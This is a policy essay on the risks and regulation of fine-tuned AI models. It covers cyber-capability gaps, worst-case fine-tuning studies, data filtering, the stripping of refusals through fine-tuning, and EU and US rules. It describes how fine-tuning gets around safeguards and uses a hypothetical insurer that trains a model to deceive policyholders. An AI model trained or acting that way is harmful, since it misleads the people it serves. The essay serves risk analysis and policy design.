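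Both *s* and *h* depend on how far open models trail closed ones. If a task needs the best closed model, someone whom the host turns away has to wait until an open model catches up, so the refusal gives defenders roughly that much time. If an open model is already good enough, the refusal does little more than make the misuser switch to it. An open model is good enough for the insurer, since talking someone out of a claim for a burst pipe doesn't require a leading model. Whether the insurer succeeds elsewhere depends more on finding someone to run the training.

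Hosts that fine-tune open-weight models have no lead over what anyone can download, and the older closed models that OpenAI still lets customers fine-tune may have only a small one.

### How far open models trail

The best recent measurements of the gap between open and closed models concern cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require an expert. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and because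 a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber abilities and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall abilities. GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

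AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open weights. But Z.ai seems to have been worried too, since it delayed releasing the weights for safety testing and at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

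The apparent size of the gap depends on the task. The journalists Baptista and Chen compared Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 with those for Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use. On finding and confirming flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Losing access to Mythos 5 would therefore matter little to someone who only wanted to find flaws, but a good deal more to someone who wanted to exploit them.

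Low prices and weak safeguards also make it easier for someone refused by one host to succeed elsewhere. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Someone refused by a host may therefore not need to fine-tune a model.

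It is therefore plausible that *s* is high for many kinds of cyber misuse and that it rises within months of each advance in closed models. AISI's measurements don't support conclusions about other subjects, such as biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

### Testing a model before publishing it

A developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to find the dangers before release and assume that some users will change the model. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests isn't enough. On StrongREJECT, a standard test of such refusals, the nine open and closed models that Thinking Machines Lab compared all scored between 98.0 and 99.8 percent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that such scores describe the model as released, not what a determined user could turn it into.

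Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to know what a skilled group could achieve with millions of dollars for computing, short of training such a model from scratch.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss model generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point. On tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with the same access to the web. Cybersecurity training made little difference. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without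 hints, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly.

The team concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available but would not significantly advance them. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give those models the same training. Their estimate of its absolute danger could be too low, though, since they used fairly small datasets and simple tools.

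Later events give some reason to worry about that second error. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's improvements in coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Few outsiders have Z.ai's staff or computing power. Still, a worst-case study can show only what its researchers got out of a model, and others may get much more.

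Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling covered more subjects. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
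- FAR.AI tested dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find Inkling's worst-case abilities. In the company's own tests, Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The company concluded from the three kinds of evidence that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. General benchmarks make this conclusion plausible. Inkling scored 63.8 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, while GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 82.7 percent.

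Both companies relied mainly on marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what already-public models allow. The reasoning resembles the displacement calculation. If people can already get an equally capable open model, releasing another doesn't change *s* much, but releasing a clearly better one raises *s* for every host that was refusing to help with the same task.

The standard is attractive because withholding a model that adds no risk would disadvantage honest users and protect nobody. But it lets the least cautious developer set the acceptable level of risk for everyone else. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any developer could compare its own model with GLM-5.3 and find little added risk, however dangerous its model was.

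Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. Ten releases in a row could each score three points above the best existing open model and all pass, yet together raise the available ability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer would then set a fixed limit, such as meaningful help for novices making a biological weapon, and wouldn't publish a model that exceeded it, even if a rival had already published one that did.

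A new release might also be no more capable than its predecessors but cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, so more people could misuse it. Unlike the Inkling assessment, Wallace and colleagues' comparison did not account for this, as they acknowledge.

### Safeguards meant to last

A safeguard must be in the weights themselves to survive their publication. Thinking Machines Lab recommends separate moderation tools for Inkling, but these help only where a business chooses to add them.

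The most promising approach is to filter the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns most of what it knows. If the developer removes documents on dangerous biology, for example, the model never learns the material, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. To restore what was filtered out, someone would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than removing a refusal.

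The evidence for filtering training data is mixed. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering worked best when developers removed material on an entire field of science or engineering. Several studies substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one of these, the filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as training did, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering did not lastingly reduce general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, or knowledge of some narrow scientific topics.

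OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data, with disappointing results. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction, and found that gpt-oss knew about as much biology as its general ability would predict. This shows that a developer can truthfully report having reduced dangerous data without making the model noticeably safer. It doesn't contradict the more successful studies, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, and a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

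Filtering is harder for cybersecurity, because defenders need to understand the same flaws that attackers exploit. In its call for research proposals, Thinking Machines asks whether fine-tuning could instead improve mainly defensive skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, while adding little to offensive ones. It suggests measuring both after training and checking that any difference persists when an attacker puts pressure on the model.

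Mistakes in filtering are also expensive to fix. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and must then either retrain the model or release it anyway. Models can also infer things that no single document states, so a filter that checks each document separately could pass documents that are dangerous only in combination.

Other developers try to make the finished weights resist harmful training, but *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that such defences generally weaken as training continues. Casper and colleagues think these methods can at most make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough to deter people. That could still reduce *s* among people with little money or skill, but it would have much less effect on a state or a well-funded criminal group.

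Neither approach would stop the insurer. Its bonus depends on ordinary insurance knowledge and persuasive language, which a developer can't filter out of a general-purpose model without making it useless to honest insurers too.

### Evidence of actual misuse

The strongest evidence that people misuse fine-tuned models concerns images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The difficulty of fine-tuning hasn't kept harmful versions from spreading, because one person can train a model and share it with many others.

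The evidence for language models is much thinner. The thousands of published models without safeguards show demand for them, but a user might want one for fiction, security research or crime. Casper and colleagues also cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Finding such a model doesn't show how many people used it, whether it worked or whether they could have done the same with an ordinary one.

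Reports of attacks rarely show whether the attackers fine-tuned a model. In August 2026, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model through a series of actions, and open-source agents can also run on closed models. The report therefore isn't evidence that the attackers had fine-tuned anything.

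Evidence about hosted models is far more detailed. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic could describe the group's targets and methods because the group was using Anthropic's service.

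That case involved Claude itself, not a customer's fine-tuned version, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous fine-tuning is. It shows that sophisticated attackers sometimes use a monitored service even though open-weight models are available. They may have found Claude more capable or more convenient, and either way they would have lost something by switching. This is modest evidence that *h*, the harm a person can still do elsewhere, was below 1 for some attackers during those months.

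Counting published cases of misuse would misleadingly make hosted models look more dangerous, simply because someone is watching them. Victims can't supply the missing cases, since a person who loses money to a fraudulent message seldom knows which model wrote it, and a policyholder who drops a valid claim may not realise that anything improper happened. Police and security firms could improve the evidence by recording which models they find on seized machines and comparing the weights with the public originals to see whether anyone had fine-tuned them.

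## Who the law holds responsible

If a regulator traced misleading answers to the insurer's fine-tuned model, it would still have to decide whether the insurer, the host or the original developer had broken a rule. The EU's AI Act deals directly with companies that change somebody else's model. US federal measures deal mostly with cloud companies' foreign customers, and laws in California and New York deal mostly with the developers of the largest models.

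### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", the company or person that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones, must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

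A company that changes another developer's model is a downstream modifier. The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifiers that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the computation that went into the original model as an indication of such a change. A modifier above that threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version and must notify the Commission.

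It is unclear how firm the one-third mark is. The guidelines call it indicative and say that each case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the mark. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company far below the mark can therefore be fairly confident, but not certain, that it isn't a provider.

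### One job measured against the mark

A common estimate of training computation is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer who fine-tunes it on 10 million:

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

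A third of the original model's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500,000 times what the customer used. Since *N* is the same in both calculations, the customer would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold.

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more computation because the model also has to write the answers. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of the insurer's two thousand questions, and each answer, with its question and policy wording, totals 1,000 tokens. Training on all 16 million tokens takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and generating the answers adds perhaps 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The total is still less than 1/200,000 of the threshold.

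Customers of closed models often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the computation used in the 10-million-token job. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

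### What falls on each party

Applied to this example, the guidelines give the following results.

| Party | Duties under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| The insurer | None, because it is far below the mark |
| The original developer | The same duties for the original model as before |
| A host that also made the model, such as OpenAI | Its duties for the original, and possibly for the fine-tuned version |
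| A host running another developer's model, such as Tinker with Qwen | None for running the job |
| A site that distributes weights, such as Hugging Face | None as provider of a model that someone else uploads |
| The authors of an open framework, such as TRL | None, because training software isn't a model |

The "possibly" for OpenAI comes from a footnote. In it, the European Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made a modification, and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example. On a managed service, the host controls the weights. If OpenAI counted as the company changing its own model, the one-third mark wouldn't apply, because the guidelines treat a provider's further training as part of the original model's life. For a model with systemic risk, OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of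 customers' versions too. But the insurer chose the data and wrote the grader, which is a good argument for treating the change as the insurer's. The guidelines leave the question to case-by-case assessment.

Developers of systemic-risk models may also have some responsibility for what customers do on their own machines. The Commission justifies the mark partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, but training it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have put it over.

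The insurer still has duties as a business that offers an AI product. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a "system", which is the model plus the interface and other software around it. A company that builds a model into a system may become the system's provider, however little it trained the model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, explain that ordinary systems mainly bring transparency duties, while high-risk uses bring much heavier ones. They count life and health insurance as high-risk but not car insurance, and home insurance seems closer to car insurance. They also argue that a firm becomes the provider of someone else's model if it puts its own name on it, as in "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT".

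The insurer's discouragement bonus might violate a different part of the Act, Article 5, which bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The ban applies regardless of how much computation the insurer used or where it trained the model. A regulator would have to prove the deception and the harm. The grader would be the best evidence of intent, but the rules for model providers don't require the insurer to keep it.

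### What an open-source release excuses

The developer of an open-weight model is exempt from some of a provider's duties if it meets the conditions. It doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for businesses that build on the model or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data because, as the European Commission notes, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which include the largest open models.

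The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model isn't open-source under the Act if its licence restricts it to research or requires businesses with many users to get an extra licence, even if its weights can be downloaded. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and can't charge for access. The developer can sell optional services alongside the model, so Thinking Machines Lab wouldn't lose the exemption merely by selling fine-tuning on Tinker.

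Developers can keep some safety restrictions. The guidelines allow them to check users' identities, if the checks don't discriminate unfairly, and to set proportionate terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model for fraud would probably qualify, but a broad right to forbid whatever the developer considers harmful might not.

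Contracts that protect a developer against its customers' changes can cause a similar problem. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that commercial developers consider audit rights, limits on the kind of fine-tuning a customer may do, and a promise from the customer to cover any fines its breach causes. The law firm warns that adding such terms to open-source models could be risky. A developer may have to choose between the exemption and the power to inspect how customers fine-tune its model.

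### Whether computation is the right test

The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model doesn't measure what the model learned. Hacker and Holweg object that even a small fine-tuning job can change a model's behaviour substantially and unexpectedly. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only the original developer has duties, nobody has to assess the new model, since the developer didn't make it and may not know it exists.

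The one-third mark could also miss large gains in ability. Z.ai got such gains by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, although the mark doesn't apply to Z.ai because it made both models. If another company started from the same public weights and got similar gains with less than a third of the original computation, the change would not count as significant by that mark. The Commission could still use its broader test of whether capabilities had changed significantly, but it would first have to learn about the model.

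Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third mark and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the mark or if the scan found major risks. Training on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, while training on a source known for hate speech would not. Hacker and Holweg also considered making every fine-tuner prove by testing that the risks hadn't changed, but thought this too heavy a burden for many businesses.

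Their test is better suited to accidents than to deliberate misuse. A hospital might discover through the scan that its data could make the model give unsafe advice. But the insurer would run its own scan, and whoever added the bonus could leave it out of the scan. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work either, because it would have to be 500,000 times lower to catch the 10-million-token job, and would then catch every honest job of the same size.

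Hacker and Holweg also propose joint testing of original and modified models, a database that records modifications, and simpler compliance options for small firms. Joint testing of a closed model would depend on the host keeping the original.

Victims may have a separate claim for compensation. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. This could help a worker who was injured because a faulty maintenance assistant misled them. It would do little for a policyholder who gave up a valid claim, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The policyholder would have to rely on insurance, consumer or contract law. The directive also exempts free and open-source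 software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers who maintain training frameworks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. It can now demand information from providers, test their models, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

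Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. An insurer using AI to price health policies therefore has another 16 months to comply. The business federation FEDIL warned its members not to mistake the delay for a general slowdown, since the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, took effect in August as planned.

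The AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026, and expects to use its formal powers when they prove insufficient. This approach suits a few large developers that the office can talk to regularly, but it is less useful with thousands of fine-tuning customers, most of whom the office has no reason to know about.

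The compute thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of them among the Commission's priorities. Raising the systemic-risk threshold would also raise the substitute mark for customers who don't know how much computation it took to train a systemic-risk model. It wouldn't affect the 70-billion-parameter example, where the mark depends only on the original training.

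### The US plan to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing to identify their foreign customers, keep records, and make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers. Under the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), these companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or banned particular foreign users.

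The proposal left open which training jobs companies would have to report. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* quotes a definition that covers models able to help with tasks such as social engineering and finding vulnerabilities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this could include every sufficiently large model, but the Commerce Secretary would set the technical conditions later. A cloud company therefore couldn't tell from the proposal whether it would have to report a small fine-tuning job on a powerful model.

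The proposal was also a poor fit for fine-tuning hosts. It covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", which clearly describes rented GPUs. The definition fits OpenAI's managed service and Tinker less well, because OpenAI's own software does the training and Tinker's customers run their programs on their own computers. The rule might therefore have excluded the host that holds the data while covering the cloud company that sees almost nothing of a job.

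The department had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021 and received 21. Many commenters supported checking customers and keeping records, but some expected skilled attackers to get around the checks. Cloud companies collected no standard set of information from new customers, though they usually asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters worried about the cost. Others wanted the rules to respect European and Californian privacy law, or warned that the threat of restrictions would send foreign customers to cloud companies in other countries.

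The department responded by scaling the requirements to a company's size and risk, and by offering companies with good anti-abuse programmes exemptions from the identity checks. These changes reduced the cost but did not address the concern about foreign competitors. A customer refused by an American cloud company could still rent GPUs abroad, and the US government would learn less about the job than before.

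The proposal was still not final in March 2025, according to AGORA. Two months earlier, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for its reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on an earlier order, from January 2021. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues for checks on cloud customers and notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed them. A draft House bill from January 2026 would also require US cloud companies to verify foreign customers, to find out whether particular foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI.

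### Later federal measures

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on remote use of restricted technology, wouldn't automatically cover every cloud service. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that under the House version, the Commerce Secretary must first find that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Senate version is narrower in another way, as it covers people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use cloud infrastructure such as servers and processors, according to a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025).

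Supporters of the bill want to close a gap in export controls. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that the computing China reportedly rents could increase its total supply by at least 60 percent in 2026. IAPS also says the Senate text avoids overreach on low-risk software services. This would spare many businesses needless checks, but the bill might then not cover fine-tuning services that customers use without renting a machine. The bill was still in Congress on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

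Without a new law to rely on, the November 2026 chip rule controlled exports of the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by people in China and other listed countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because the Commerce Department doesn't think they pose the same threat.

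These measures all concern foreign users, so they would not cover an American insurer training on rented American GPUs. They also place no duties on people who only publish training software, since those people don't rent out computing or export chips.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish safety information and report critical safety incidents, a category meant mainly for catastrophic harm. A developer's later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, but the threshold is about 16 times the computation originally used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. A customer who fine-tunes a larger model doesn't have to count the computation someone else used to train it.

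New York's legislature also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a cost threshold of $100 million, when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A company like OpenAI can have duties under such laws because of the models it trains from scratch. Neither selling nor buying a fine-tuning service brings a company above the threshold.

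### Who would carry a new duty

A rule for fine-tuning could require customers to keep the training data, grader and final checkpoint for a set period, and to report serious harm. For a LoRA job like the insurer's, storage would cost little because the dataset and added weights are small. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the insurer would have to keep policyholders' questions for longer, and thieves could also steal them from the host if it kept a copy. A regulator could reduce this risk by leaving the records with the customer and having the host keep only hashes of them. The hashes would reveal whether the insurer later edited the grader, without showing the host its contents.

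Such a rule would be harder to apply to volunteers, because somebody who fine-tunes a small model at home and uploads it may have no money for legal advice or safety tests. The AI Act partly avoids this problem, since it covers models that people supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing. Article 25 also requires many suppliers of tools for high-risk systems to agree in writing to help the system's provider comply, but it exempts those who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence.

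Requiring a framework's maintainers to identify its users would achieve even less. TRL's maintainers don't operate the machines that run it, and anyone can copy the code without contacting them. They could add an option that saves the grader and a hash of the data at the start of each job. This would help honest users prove what they had done, but anyone with something to hide could delete that code from their own copy.
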